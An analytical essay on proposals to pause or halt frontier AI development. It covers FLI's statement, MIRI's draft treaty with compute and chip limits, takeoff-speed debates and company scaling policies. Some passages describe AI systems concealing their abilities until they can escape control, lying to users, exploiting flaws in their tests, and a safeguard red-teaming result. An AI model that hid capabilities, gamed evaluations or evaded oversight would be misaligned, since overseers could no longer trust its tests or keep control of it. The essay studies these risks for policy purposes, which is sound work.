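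Hardin writes that leading experts expect superintelligence in less than ten years. The statement's demand would be the same if they expected it in thirty, so by the first section's test it rests on surprise. That label fits the statement less well than it fits PauseAI, because someone who was sure of the date could also sign. The statement depends on the claim that nobody can yet show superintelligence to be safe. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, a signatory, similarly describes it as a requirement for adequate safety measures rather than a ban or moratorium "in the usual sense".

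Polls could measure public support, once someone decided which countries to survey and what percentage was enough. FLI's own poll of Americans found that 64% wanted no superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable, and that 5% supported the current unregulated development. Tegmark inferred from the second figure that 95% of Americans do not want a race to superintelligence. That doesn't follow, since some of the 95% may have had no opinion or wanted only light regulation.

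Scientific consensus is harder to measure. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) considers giving the job to a council of experts. Governments could, for example, ask it to compare the chance of human extinction over the next 25 years with and without the restrictions. But governments might weigh unemployment against extinction differently from the council, or want to take more or less risk, so they would hesitate to let it decide for them.

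The alternative is to set the council narrower questions, such as whether researchers have solved a list of agreed problems. Finke gives an example of how such a test can mislead. Testers spent 3,000 hours attacking an AI system's safeguards, and none got harmful output on all ten test cases. When the developers opened the challenge to anyone, several people succeeded on all ten within five days. A council that met after the private test might have declared the problem solved.

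Finke examined eight arms-control and environmental regimes, from the Washington Naval Treaty to the Paris Agreement, and found none with criteria for ending the whole agreement once it had achieved its purpose. They mostly set out how a country may leave. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), covered in the next section, proposes a treaty that also makes expert consensus a condition for resuming.

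### The argument from an unknown date

The reasoning behind an early stop has four steps:

1. Nobody knows when AI development will become dangerous.
2. Stopping too late is irreversible.
3. Stopping too early is recoverable.
4. Governments should therefore stop early.

There is good evidence that the date is uncertain. MIRI's *Why expect smarter-than-human AI to be developed any time soon?* points out that scaling laws track quantities with no known relation to human-level ability, so reading a date from them requires guessing where on the curve that ability lies. Forecasters have also misjudged important milestones. *When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?*, from If Anyone Builds It, notes that superforecasters, people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments, gave a 2.3% chance that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad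 by 2025, which it did in July of that year.

Surveys of researchers show how wide the uncertainty is. Finke cites a late 2023 survey by Katja Grace and colleagues of 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences. The combined forecast gave a 10% chance by 2027, and a 50% chance by 2047, that unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people. A year earlier, the 50% date had been 2060. For the 2023 question about automating every occupation, the 50% date was 2116. The task and occupation questions describe almost the same achievement, so the 69-year gap suggests that many respondents had no settled view.

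These estimates are three years old, and people who work on AI risk expect much less time. Reed reports that Geoffrey Irving, formerly chief scientist at the UK AI Security Institute, expects superintelligence in roughly two to three years. Rodriguez and Cox report that Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, puts his median date for fully automated AI research at the end of 2028. Irving and Kokotajlo both want governments to slow AI down, so their forecasts can't replace a survey of the whole field.

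Disagreement this wide supports the first step, but less strongly than it may seem to. If forecasters keep having to move their dates earlier, they have a bias they can correct, and correcting it makes the forecast date earlier, not unknowable. A spread of dates can also still inform planning. *AI risk timelines* proposes planning around the year by which the chance reaches 10%, rather than 50%. In the 2023 survey that year was 2027, so a government following the rule would already be acting. But it would be acting on a probability, and could change its plans when the probability changed.

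The second step, that stopping too late is irreversible, holds if the harm is extinction or a permanent loss of control. Not every earlier failure would be irreversible, though, and some might serve as warnings. The conditional treaty in *New AI safety treaty paper out!* rests on that hope. Countries would pause only when their AI safety institutes judged the risk unacceptable. The institutes would have to recognise the danger before it did permanent damage, and supporters of an immediate stop doubt anyone can do that.

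The weight irreversibility deserves depends on how likely the catastrophe is. In the 2023 survey, the median estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment was 5% or 10%, depending on the question's wording. Between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction. Researchers have no tested method for estimating these probabilities, so the numbers are best read as a measure of concern. Still, most industries would not be allowed to continue with a product that so many of their own specialists considered this dangerous.

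The third step is the weakest. If advanced AI would have cured diseases, some people will die because of a pause, and lifting it later won't undo that. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom's formal model, discussed in a later section, includes those deaths and often favours accepting a high risk. A long pause might also become permanent. A commenter on *Deconfusing Pauses* thought that a moratorium of years or decades could be very valuable, "but only if we eventually lift it", because never building superintelligence would itself forfeit most of humanity's potential.

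A pause could also come too early. One commenter on *AI risk timelines* wanted to wait until AI had made safety research perhaps ten times faster, because each month of a pause would then achieve much more. Another asked why anyone should be confident that AI will be able to automate safety research before it can cause a catastrophe. Both positions depend on a forecast of which ability will come first, so not knowing the date isn't enough to support either.

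Stopping for a year therefore makes sense if the chance that it prevents a catastrophe, multiplied by the size of the loss, exceeds the harm from a year's delay. Extinction may well be so much worse than delay that even a low probability of preventing it is enough, but this argument relies on a probability, not on irreducible surprise. PauseAI makes the same argument on its Australian page, where it claims no certainty but considers the probability of very bad outcomes "more than high enough to justify a pause".

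### How long uncertainty lasts

Even if the argument justifies stopping, it doesn't determine for how long. Suppose that development carries a constant 0.2% monthly chance of irreversible catastrophe, or about 2.4% a year. The table gives the chance of catastrophe during the first ten years after a pause ends, assuming that safety work during the pause lowers the monthly risk, which then stays constant.

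| Length of pause | Safety work achieves nothing | Monthly risk halves every 20 years | Monthly risk halves every five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six months | 21% | 21% | 20% |
| Five years | 21% | 18% | 11% |
| Twenty years | 21% | 11% | 1.5% |

If safety work achieves nothing, a pause of any length only postpones the danger. If it halves the risk every five years, a 20-year pause is much better than a five-year one. The right length therefore depends on a forecast of safety research, which cannot be derived from uncertainty about when the danger will arrive. Belrose's objection that researchers learn little without stronger models to study had limited force against a six-month pause, but it is central here because, if it is correct, the table's first column applies.

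People with similar fears propose pauses or slowdowns of very different lengths. Finke suggests five years. In Axios' *First look* (2026), Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote the AI Futures Project's plan for a slowdown, talks about spreading development over "maybe a decade or so". ControlAI proposes 20 years, while PauseAI and FLI don't specify a length. Different guesses about safety work and politics could explain the whole range, even if everyone agreed on when AI becomes dangerous.

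### The burden of proof

A pause with no fixed length ends only when the condition for lifting it is met, and critics can object that nobody may ever be able to show that it has been. PauseAI's condition is especially demanding because it requires a guarantee of safety, and PauseAI warns that testing a model is not enough to provide one.

Advocates mainly reply that this is the developers' problem. ControlAI would make companies demonstrate, before they run an AI, that it will not use forbidden capabilities. The philosopher Toby Ord takes a similar position in *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*. He prefers a moratorium to a pause because people expect a pause to end by itself, whereas a moratorium stays until society finds a compelling case for lifting it. He also thinks that anyone who imposes enormous risks on strangers should have to meet ordinary standards of evidence.

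Placing the burden of proof on developers is a strong reply to the complaint that an indefinite stop is unfair to them. It also removes the need to date the danger, since a company that can't show its product is safe has no claim to build it, whether next year or in ten years. But it doesn't establish what would count as proof. A drug company carries the same burden, but it knows which trials a regulator will accept. Nobody has designed an equivalent trial for superintelligence, so a developer could do everything possible and still not know whether it had done enough.

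Finke's proposal tries to deal with this by setting a deadline for the missing standard. Countries would limit training computation for five years while a new organisation worked out the conditions for relaxing the limit. These conditions would cover rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption, and the member states would have to approve them. If the states could not agree, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it.

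Forecasts support five years no better than 20, but the organisation would at least have a defined task. If it fails and a powerful member refuses the extension, development would resume with the safety question still unresolved. Under FLI's wording, the prohibition would stay in place after the same failure.

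## MIRI's proposed treaty: a halt with no end date

The most detailed plan for a halt comes from MIRI. The idea goes back to March 2023, when MIRI's co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky explained in TIME why he had not signed FLI's open letter. He thought the six-month moratorium it proposed was better than none but far too short. It had taken more than 60 years to get from the first ideas about AI to the systems of 2023, and he thought making superhuman AI safe could easily take at least half as long.

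In the first section's formula, S is therefore 30 years or more. This estimate is rough because the 60 years reflect slow computers as well as the difficulty of the ideas. Yudkowsky did not turn it into an end date. He wanted an "indefinite and worldwide" moratorium on large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or armed forces, and a ceiling on training computation that would fall as algorithms improved.

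### Predicting the outcome but not the date

Yudkowsky and his MIRI colleague Nate Soares forecast in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, that every human being will die if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like current methods. They think this outcome is easy to predict but very hard to date. *Book Review*, an essay on the book, quotes them as writing that they don't know whether humanity has ten years left, and that nobody knows where the point of no return lies. Quirk's *Is It Cringe To Believe AI Will Kill Us All?* quotes their comparison with an ice cube in hot water. Anyone can predict that the ice will melt, but nobody can calculate where each molecule will be in ten minutes.

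The comparison clarifies their logic but overstates the evidence. People have watched ice melt many times, and physicists can explain why it does. The prediction about superintelligence rests only on a chain of argument: training gives an AI preferences that its developers didn't choose, keeping people alive is unlikely to be the best way to satisfy those preferences, and a superintelligence would win any conflict. Each step is plausible, but nobody has tested the chain. *Book Review* agrees with the conclusion but would add "probably". *I enjoyed most of IABIED* praises the book's explanation of the risk but complains that it leaves out crucial counterarguments.

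The argument from an unknown date needs some probability that the danger is real. Near-certainty would be enough, and Yudkowsky and Soares put the probability close to 100%. Scher and colleagues, who wrote MIRI's draft agreement, argue that even a 10% chance of extinction would justify a halt. Someone can therefore support the treaty without sharing Yudkowsky and Soares's near-certainty, although at 10% the downsides of a halt, and the chance that it fails, matter much more.

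The case for halting now also depends on three claims: AI could pass a dangerous level without anyone noticing, the first serious failure could be impossible to recover from, and there might be no usable warning.

Yudkowsky and Soares point to human evolution to support the idea that AI could reach a critical level unnoticed. *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, a page on their book's companion site, explains that a human brain is three or four times the size of a chimpanzee's and has much the same parts, yet only humans went to the Moon. Nobody knows which change made the difference, so nobody can tell from examining a current model how far it is from a similar threshold. If an unofficial estimate of GPT-4's size is right, AI models grew about a thousandfold between GPT-2 and GPT-4, equivalent to more than five successive increases as large as the one between chimpanzees and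 people. None of these increases produced a runaway AI, which suggests that size alone does not set the threshold but doesn't show where the threshold is.

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that humanity gets only one attempt at controlling an AI that is able to escape, because failure would be final. Developers can experiment on weaker systems first, but those systems couldn't escape human control even if they tried, and their good behaviour may not carry over to a system that could.

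In a debate with the alignment researcher Paul Christiano (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021), Yudkowsky argued that an AI able to hide only 95% of what it is doing expects people to catch it, so it has good reason to wait until it can hide everything. The most useful warning, a failed attempt to seize control, might therefore never come. But there have already been lesser warnings, such as the models Scher and colleagues cite that lie to users and exploit flaws in their tests. The book argues that people often ignore warnings, as they did for decades with lead in petrol.

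By the first section's test, this is a forecast that the date will be a surprise, because Yudkowsky and Soares would want the same treaty if AI progress were half as fast. But they base their prediction of the outcome on a mechanism, and they could in principle give up the halt if somebody showed that the mechanism was wrong.

### Abrupt or continuous gains

The mathematician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that a machine cleverer than any person could design a still cleverer one, leading to an "intelligence explosion". Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, tried to make the question quantitative. The answer depends on the returns to reinvestment, meaning how much more ability an AI gains when it uses its existing ability to improve itself.

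Yudkowsky illustrated this with the first nuclear reactor, a pile of uranium and graphite that Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in December 1942. Each neutron led, on average, to k new ones. The reaction dies away if k is below 1 and grows exponentially if k is above 1. Fermi's team raised k to 1.0006, and the neutron count doubled every two minutes until they shut the pile down 28 minutes later. It grew this slowly only because 0.6% of the neutrons came out after a delay. Without the delay, the same k would have doubled the count every tenth of a second, and the 14 doublings would have taken 1.4 seconds.

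Fermi understood the physics well enough to calculate that the pile would become self-sustaining between the 56th and 57th layers of uranium. Someone who had only extrapolated from past neutron counts would have had no warning. Yudkowsky thinks AI researchers are in that position, because they have no theory of what the equivalent of k is or how it changes.

For AI, he described three cases:

- **Below 1, self-improvement fizzles out.** Suppose that an amount of work w yields an improvement of only log(w). If w is 1,000, the first round yields 6.908 units. Reinvesting them raises the total to 6.915, and further rounds change almost nothing.
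- **Slightly above 1, growth speeds up gradually.** AI does a rising share of the world's mental work, and people have some time to react.
- **Far above 1, there is an explosion.** An AI rewrites its own software or acquires more computers, and improves too quickly to need new chip factories.

Yudkowsky favoured the third case. He argued that evolution did not need exponentially more time for each step from early hominids to modern humans, and that humans could never reinvest their discoveries in bigger or faster brains, as an AI could. The argument is reasonable, but it relies on a single evolutionary lineage. Even in 2013, he listed the date of an intelligence explosion among the things researchers probably could not know.

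Christiano made the opposing case in 2018. He expected AI that was "merely very powerful" to come before incredibly powerful AI and to transform the world almost as much. By his definition, a takeoff is slow if world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. The label is misleading, because doubling in four years requires growth of 19% a year, while output growing at 3% a year takes 23 years to double. AI Impacts, a research project, compares this definition with Nick Bostrom's, in which a slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries and a moderate one lasts months or years. Christiano's slow takeoff could easily be moderate by Bostrom's standard.

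Christiano and Yudkowsky disagreed most sharply about what the evolution from chimpanzees to humans implies for AI. Christiano argued that evolution never selected for the ability to build a civilisation, so that ability could jump as a side effect of something else. He expected the usefulness of AI to rise more steadily, because companies work to make their systems useful. Yudkowsky replied that a forerunner with 95% of the technology need not have even 10% of the effect. He gave the example of the Chicago pile reactor, which was almost critical an hour before it became critical but had produced very little power. He also expected economic growth to be a poor warning sign. If regulators take a year to approve a vaccine, an AI that designs one in an hour instead of a day hardly changes the economy.

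Christiano still gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*. The evidence since then favours him on measured ability, because METR's time horizon has risen along a fairly smooth curve. It is less useful for testing Yudkowsky's claim that smooth growth in ability can produce a sudden change in what AI can do to the world.

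A government could accept all of Christiano's argument and still have too little time to negotiate a treaty. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* compares a continuous takeoff to skiing down Mount Everest, where no point is much higher than the next but the descent is still deadly. It describes Tom Davidson's projection that AI would go from being able to do 20% of jobs, weighted by economic value, to all of them in about three years, and become significantly superhuman within another year. The United States and the Soviet Union negotiated on and off for nine years before they signed the START nuclear arms treaty in 1991. If governments began talks when AI reached the 20% mark, they would have less than half as long to reach an agreement.

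The companion site therefore treats the speed of takeoff as affecting how urgent a halt is, but not the forecast that superintelligence would be fatal. Continuous progress would justify a later halt only if governments responded to the early signs faster than they usually act on arms control.

### The limits in MIRI's agreement

Scher and colleagues published their draft agreement in November 2025. Under it, the United States and China would lead a coalition of countries, and the halt would begin when the agreement took effect. The draft defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody can safely test whether an AI has that ability, so the coalition would presume that any unauthorised work beyond the agreement's limits was aimed at building superintelligence.

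Most of the limits use FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations in a training run. The chip limit uses Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip, as its unit.

| Provision | Limit | Forecast it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on new training runs | Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Smaller models are not dangerous with current algorithms |
| Ban on further training of existing models | Above 10²³ FLOP | More training could make an existing model dangerous |
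| Approval and monitoring | From 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Inspectors would recognise dangerous abilities as they appeared |
| Chips kept in declared facilities | Clusters above 16 H100s | Dangerous training will continue to need many specialised chips |
| Research restrictions | Better training methods and AI chips | Progress in either would otherwise defeat the other limits |
| No end date | Conditions left for later | Nobody can say how long the safety work will take |

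The treaty would ban new training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, which is below the existing frontier. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 had used 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and by mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models beyond the limit. PauseAI's limit is ten times higher. Scher and colleagues would have preferred to limit what models can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training. They set the number low to leave a margin for surprises and better algorithms. This still requires a judgement that danger lies above 10²⁴ FLOP, so the draft does not rely only on the claim that capabilities are unpredictable.

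To train a model in the monitored range, a developer would first have to hand over the training code, the data and an estimate of the computation needed. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve the run in writing, after checking that it used only methods on an approved list. The coalition could pause the run if the model showed worrying abilities. The coalition would also learn from models in this range whether algorithms were improving despite the research restrictions.

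The chip limit supports the training limits. Sixteen H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would need 7.3 days to perform 10²² operations and two years to perform 10²⁴. Someone with undeclared chips could therefore enter the monitored range undetected, but reaching the banned range would be impractical. *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from If Anyone Builds It, notes that sixteen is twice the limit suggested in the book. Yudkowsky and Soares admit that nobody knows how to calculate "the fatal number", and both chip limits are guesses intended to be low enough to be safe.

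Verification would begin with finding the chips. Countries would have 120 days to move all larger clusters into declared facilities and register them, and would update the register at least every 90 days. Inspectors could measure power use and network traffic, or rerun declared work to check that the operator described it honestly. New chips would be easier to track, because the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced logic chips and the Dutch company ASML alone makes a machine needed to produce them.

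Research is harder to inspect than hardware. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. Governments would interview them, track where they worked and protect whistleblowers. This might catch a large project, but Scher and colleagues concede that a few researchers with ordinary computers could work on a new approach to AI unnoticed.

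According to MIRI's *Summary*, the coalition's technical body would test new models to update the training thresholds, and members would review the whole agreement every three years. In an emergency, the head of the technical body could change a threshold immediately, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the Executive Council approved it. The council would at first consist of the United States and China, each with a veto. Either could therefore prevent the limits from being relaxed too early, but could also block a tightening that better algorithms had made necessary. The version on the book's site has a 15-member council that decides most questions by majority. That would make tightening easier, although a great power that lost an important vote might leave.

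### Why a fixed compute cap wears out

A cap on operations limits capability only while algorithms stay the same. If algorithms become g times as efficient each year, a fixed cap allows gᵗ times as much effective compute (computation adjusted for better algorithms) after t years. Scher and colleagues use a threefold annual improvement, from a 2024 estimate by Ho and colleagues. At that rate, the same cap allows 243 times (3⁵) as much effective compute after five years.

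The threefold figure is an average of past progress, and future progress may be faster or slower. The last column of the table shows how this rate affects the time until a developer could match today's 10²⁴-FLOP model with only 10²² FLOP, the threshold below which nobody has to report a training run.

| Annual gain in efficiency | Effective compute under the same cap after five years | Years until 10²² FLOP does the work of 10²⁴ |
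|---|---|---|
| 5 times | 3,125 times | 2.9 |
| 3 times | 243 times | 4.2 |
| 2 times | 32 times | 6.6 |
| 1.5 times | 7.6 times | 11 |
| 1.2 times | 2.5 times | 25 |

Even if the true rate were only twofold, the cap would fail long before Yudkowsky's 30 years were over.

The coalition could lower the cap each year, as Yudkowsky proposed in 2023, but the chip limit would have to fall with it. MIRI estimates that an H100 has three to ten times the capacity of most home computers. In 3.5 to 4.6 years, at a threefold annual gain, one home computer could do what 16 H100s can do now. Governments would then have to monitor people's own machines. Scher and colleagues doubt this is possible and consider it morally undesirable.

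Averages also don't show sudden advances. Ho and colleagues estimated that the transformer, the design behind modern language models, by itself cut the computation needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to nearly two years of progress at the average rate. If another advance that large occurred, the coalition might learn of it only after somebody had used it.

For these reasons the draft also restricts research on training methods for general-purpose AI, on training spread over many sites, and on better AI chips and ways to make them. A division of the technical body would decide which projects to ban and which only to monitor. Research on particular uses, such as medical diagnosis, could continue. This boundary would be hard to enforce, because a method invented for one task may work for many. The transformer, for example, first appeared in a paper on machine translation.

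To keep the gap between the two training thresholds from closing for 25 years, the coalition would have to hold annual gains to about 20%, a tenth of the 200% that Scher and colleagues assume for unrestricted research. If the restrictions stopped three-quarters of the annual gain, the remaining 50% would close the gap in 11 years.

AI models that can do research make the agreement harder to verify. When Scher and colleagues wrote the draft, they judged that existing models could not do much to advance superintelligence, so the agreement could let people keep using them. METR's estimate for Anthropic suggests this is no longer true. Inspectors would now have to check what permitted models were working on, as well as whether anyone was training new ones. Scher and colleagues had warned that such checks would be more intrusive and might become impossible if governments waited too long.

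### Leaving the halt

None of the agreement's 15 articles sets a condition for ending the halt. In their commentary, Scher and colleagues suggest some: a field of alignment research that has solved problems for years, agreement about which methods would work on superintelligence, strong controls on misuse, and a single, cautious development project under global monitoring. They leave the details open and add that governments may also want answers to unemployment and the concentration of power.

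These conditions fit badly with the book's claim that humanity gets only one attempt. If success with weaker AI is a poor guide to superintelligence, even a long record of it would not show that a method was ready. Researchers would need a theory explaining why the method would also work on superintelligence, much as Fermi used physics to predict what the next layer of uranium would do. The coalition could authorise exceptions for safety evaluations, even above the cap, which partly answers Belrose's objection that researchers learn little without stronger models. But the exceptions could not include a trial of superintelligence itself.

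Scher and colleagues reply that the difficulty of alignment is unknown, so governments should prepare for a long halt and can shorten it if the problem proves easier. They accept that a pause of about five years might reduce the risk substantially, but say it might not be enough. Preparing for a long halt is sensible as long as the halt is easy to shorten. But under the draft's rules, any fundamental change needs the agreement of both the United States and China, so one that benefited from the halt could keep it going after it was no longer needed for safety.

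A faster way to end the halt would be to have AI do the alignment research. Scher and colleagues think this might work but consider it an irresponsible gamble, because any AI able to solve the problem may be too capable to trust. Their objection would be much weaker if researchers found a level of ability at which AI was useful for this work and still controllable. The draft treaty doesn't assign anyone to look for that level above the cap.

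### Restarting after decades

A long halt might also make the eventual takeoff faster because of the overhang Belrose described. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* presents the opposite strategy, in which powerful AI arrives soon but develops gradually. If that is right, decades of delay could replace a gradual takeoff now with an abrupt one later.

MIRI's agreement would limit the buildup of unused potential better than FLI's six-month pause would have, because it restricts research on chips and algorithms as well as large training runs. The coalition could also limit the number of AI chips made each year. If these restrictions held, there would be little buildup. When training resumed, the coalition could raise the training cap in small steps and test the models at each one.

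The chips that already exist are the more immediate problem. On the assumptions behind the 16-chip limit, a data centre with 100,000 H100s could perform 10²⁴ operations in under three hours and 10²⁶ in 12 days. A country that seized its own monitored data centres could train a model with a hundred times the compute the cap allows before other countries had agreed on a response. Scher and colleagues considered shutting down the chips and their supply chain, after which a rogue country might need a decade or more to rebuild. They chose to keep the chips so that people could keep using current AI, and to rely on inspectors to detect a violation early. A member that wanted to leave would have to give 12 months' notice, during which the coalition could remove that member's capacity to build superintelligence, so a government planning to race for superintelligence would have little reason to give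 notice.

### Enforcement

Scher and colleagues think inspectors could easily find a secret data centre with 100,000 chips and probably one with 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000, and expect clusters of fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find. Better algorithms could allow a dangerous project to use fewer chips, so successful enforcement also depends on the research restrictions.

The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, the draft's main model, has limited the spread of nuclear weapons, but India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea still acquired them. The world has survived those failures, but MIRI forecasts that it would not survive one superintelligence, so the draft allows members to act against countries that never signed. They would start with measures such as sanctions and, as a last resort, could use cyberattacks or military force against the AI facility involved. Yudkowsky had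 said in 2023 that countries should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike, even at some risk of nuclear retaliation. He later cited Israel's 1981 attack on Iraq's unfinished Osirak reactor as a precedent.

The unknown threshold weakens the plan most here. Israel knew that Osirak was a reactor and roughly what Iraq might do with it, but a coalition that found an illegal training run of 10²⁵ FLOP would not know whether the result would be catastrophic or no better than a model from 2024. The draft's presumption that every violation is an attempt at superintelligence settles that question legally, but a president deciding whether to bomb a nuclear power would want to know how likely the presumption was to be true.

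Critics also worry that a system for tracking chips and researchers would help authoritarian governments. Scher and colleagues admit the risk and propose narrow powers and shared control. They argue that having no treaty is worse, because a company that built a controllable superintelligence might give one to ten people unrivalled power. Their argument depends on somebody building superintelligence fairly soon if there is no treaty. If superintelligence is many decades away, the surveillance would start long before the danger it was meant to prevent.

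Yudkowsky did not expect governments to adopt his proposal. Scher and colleagues wrote that neither the United States nor China was worried enough in 2025 to agree to a halt, and they suggest building up to one, starting with transparency about chips and joint work on verification. For now, the reviewer in *Book Review* would only prepare a treaty in case it is needed. The website for *If Anyone Builds It* advises against relying on such preparation alone, because the situation may not become much clearer before it is too late.

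A treaty that worked at first would have to keep working for a long time. If, for illustration, there were a 2% chance each year that somebody evaded it and built superintelligence, the chance over 30 years would be about 45%. Scher and colleagues recognise that leaders might one day have to weigh the risk of a secret project against the risk of ending the agreement and building superintelligence themselves. A government that feared a rival could then end the halt before the alignment problem was solved.

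## Company commitments to stop at a measured capability

MIRI wants governments to stop frontier AI development now because nobody can say where the danger begins. Some researchers who shared much of that worry instead proposed a conditional pause, in which a developer promises to stop training or releasing models if tests find a dangerous ability and the safeguards for it aren't ready. Nobody has to predict a date, because the pause starts only after a test finds such an ability.

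Anthropic (2023) made such a promise in its Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 19 September 2023. A week later, METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) made the general case for these policies. METR, then named ARC Evals, had advised Anthropic on its version. METR hoped the idea would appeal both to people who wanted a moratorium, because development would pause if dangerous abilities appeared, and to people who thought it too early to worry, because development would otherwise continue. It added that this works only if the tests are accurate enough.

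### The promise of 2023

Anthropic sorted models into AI Safety Levels, loosely based on the biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous organisms. It put Claude 2, its model at the time, at level 2, meaning it showed early signs of dangerous abilities but posed no real risk of catastrophe. A model would need level 3 safeguards if access to it substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse, compared with search engines and textbooks. It would also need them if it succeeded at 50% of a set of tasks designed to show early signs that it could copy itself and survive without human help.

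When a test gave a warning, Anthropic could continue training only if the security measures for the next level were already in place. Otherwise, it would pause and check whether the test had been set too cautiously. If so, Anthropic would write a better test. If the warning was right, training would stay stopped until Anthropic had defined the next level and put its security measures in place. If the model had already passed the dangerous level, Anthropic would lock away its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and executives would consider deleting them.

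This pause has clear conditions for starting and ending, and it lasts until the developer has built the safeguards. Anthropic did not need to estimate either S or T, the two quantities in the first section's formula. METR wrote that a policy might commit a developer to an indefinite pause if AI could cause human extinction or automate AI research, because the necessary safeguards might require scientific advances that nobody can schedule.

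### Why not pause immediately?

Two of the people who developed the idea thought an immediate pause would be safer if the whole world agreed to it. Karnofsky (2023), in *We're Not Ready*, put the chance of transformative AI within a few years above 10% and wrote that even decades might not be enough to prepare. If everyone shared his views, he would have immediately stopped general improvements in AI and the production of more training chips. But he expected a campaign for that to produce only a partial pause, perhaps a temporary ban on large training runs in a few countries while chips and algorithms kept improving. He thought a conditional pause could win support from people who believed the danger was distant, and governments could tighten the conditions later. Karnofsky disclosed that he was married to Anthropic's president and, through her, had a financial interest in Anthropic and OpenAI.

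Christiano (2023), in *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation*, estimated that very good policies of this kind could cut the risk perhaps tenfold. He assumed that international regulation would back them and that strong signs of dangerous abilities would probably appear before a catastrophe. He put the chance that Anthropic's level 3 tests would trigger before an irreversible catastrophe at well over 90%. One commenter found the tenfold figure implausible, because a pause of a few years would do little if alignment was very hard. Christiano replied that good policies would then require a much longer pause, and that evidence of danger would make such a pause easier to get.

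These commitments assume, as Christiano does, that AI capabilities will improve gradually, so a test should detect a dangerous ability before a far more dangerous one exists. If Yudkowsky is right that an AI would hide its abilities, the tests may miss them. Anthropic warned in 2023 that a level 4 model might know enough to conceal what it could do.

### Testing intervals and the safety buffer

The promise also depends on a forecast that abilities will grow smoothly enough for tests to catch them in time. Anthropic planned to test after every fourfold increase in effective compute, even in the middle of a training run, and every three months to catch gains from fine-tuning and new tools. The tests were meant to trigger early, leaving a sixfold safety buffer in effective compute between the warning and the real danger. To track effective compute, Anthropic proposed measures such as a model's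 error in predicting text, which OpenAI later suggested as a limit in its own right.

Suppose that a warning test begins to trigger at 10²⁶ operations and the ability becomes dangerous at 6 × 10²⁶. Anthropic tests a model at 0.9 × 10²⁶ and finds nothing. The next test, at 3.6 × 10²⁶, triggers the warning, and training stops a factor of 1.7 short of the dangerous level. In the worst case, the first test falls just below 10²⁶ and the second just below 4 × 10²⁶, which leaves a factor of 1.5. Anthropic made the sixfold buffer larger than the fourfold interval between tests so that training could safely continue while its staff ran them.

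Suppose the ability appears more abruptly, so that the warning test still begins to trigger at 10²⁶ operations but the danger begins at 2 × 10²⁶. The test at 0.9 × 10²⁶ again finds nothing, and by the test at 3.6 × 10²⁶ the model is well past the dangerous level. Anthropic would have missed the threshold despite following its schedule exactly.

The testing schedule is reliable only if the true gap between warning and danger is at least as large as the testing interval. If the gap is smaller, whether the warning comes in time depends on where the tests fall. When they fall at random on a logarithmic scale, the chance that the first warning comes too late is 1 − ln(gap)/ln(interval).

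Anthropic (2026) notes that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of its own. Their testing intervals differed from Anthropic's. In its Preparedness Framework of December 2023, OpenAI planned to run tests whenever effective compute more than doubled. In its Frontier Safety Framework of May 2024, Google DeepMind aimed to run them at every sixfold increase. The table gives the chance of missing a threshold with each interval, assuming perfect tests and ignoring the extra tests that companies run at set times.

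| True gap between warning and danger | Tests at every doubling (OpenAI, 2023) | Tests at every fourfold increase (Anthropic, 2023) | Tests at every sixfold increase (Google DeepMind, 2024) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 times | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 4 times | 0% | 0% | 23% |
| 3 times | 0% | 21% | 39% |
| 2 times | 0% | 50% | 61% |
| 1.5 times | 42% | 71% | 77% |
| 1.2 times | 74% | 87% | 90% |

Whether a gap of six is realistic depends on the ability and on how testers score it. Partial credit can widen the gap by giving an earlier signal, as it did in Schaeffer and colleagues' arithmetic tests, but only if testers know which partial skill to measure. A commenter on Christiano's essay who had helped draft Anthropic's testing method invited critics to argue that fourfold intervals were too wide.

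A buffer in effective compute also gives developers less time to build safeguards when progress speeds up. Anthropic has used an illustrative baseline in which effective compute grows ninefold a year, threefold from more computation and threefold from better algorithms. At that rate, a model takes almost ten months to cross a sixfold buffer. If AI research doubled the rate of progress, effective compute would grow 81-fold a year and the same buffer would last less than five months.

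Some capability gains need no new training run. Better prompting, or connecting a model to other software, can reveal abilities that earlier tests missed. Anthropic planned for this in 2023 by promising to halt sales to new customers if a released model later proved able to pass the capability tests, though the model would already be in use by then.

### How firm the promises were

OpenAI's 2023 framework was about as firm as Anthropic's. OpenAI rated each model's risk from low to critical. It promised not to release a model that scored above medium with safeguards in place, and to stop developing one that scored above high. Google DeepMind kept the option of taking extra precautions instead of pausing work. When OpenAI revised its framework in April 2025, it said it might relax its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

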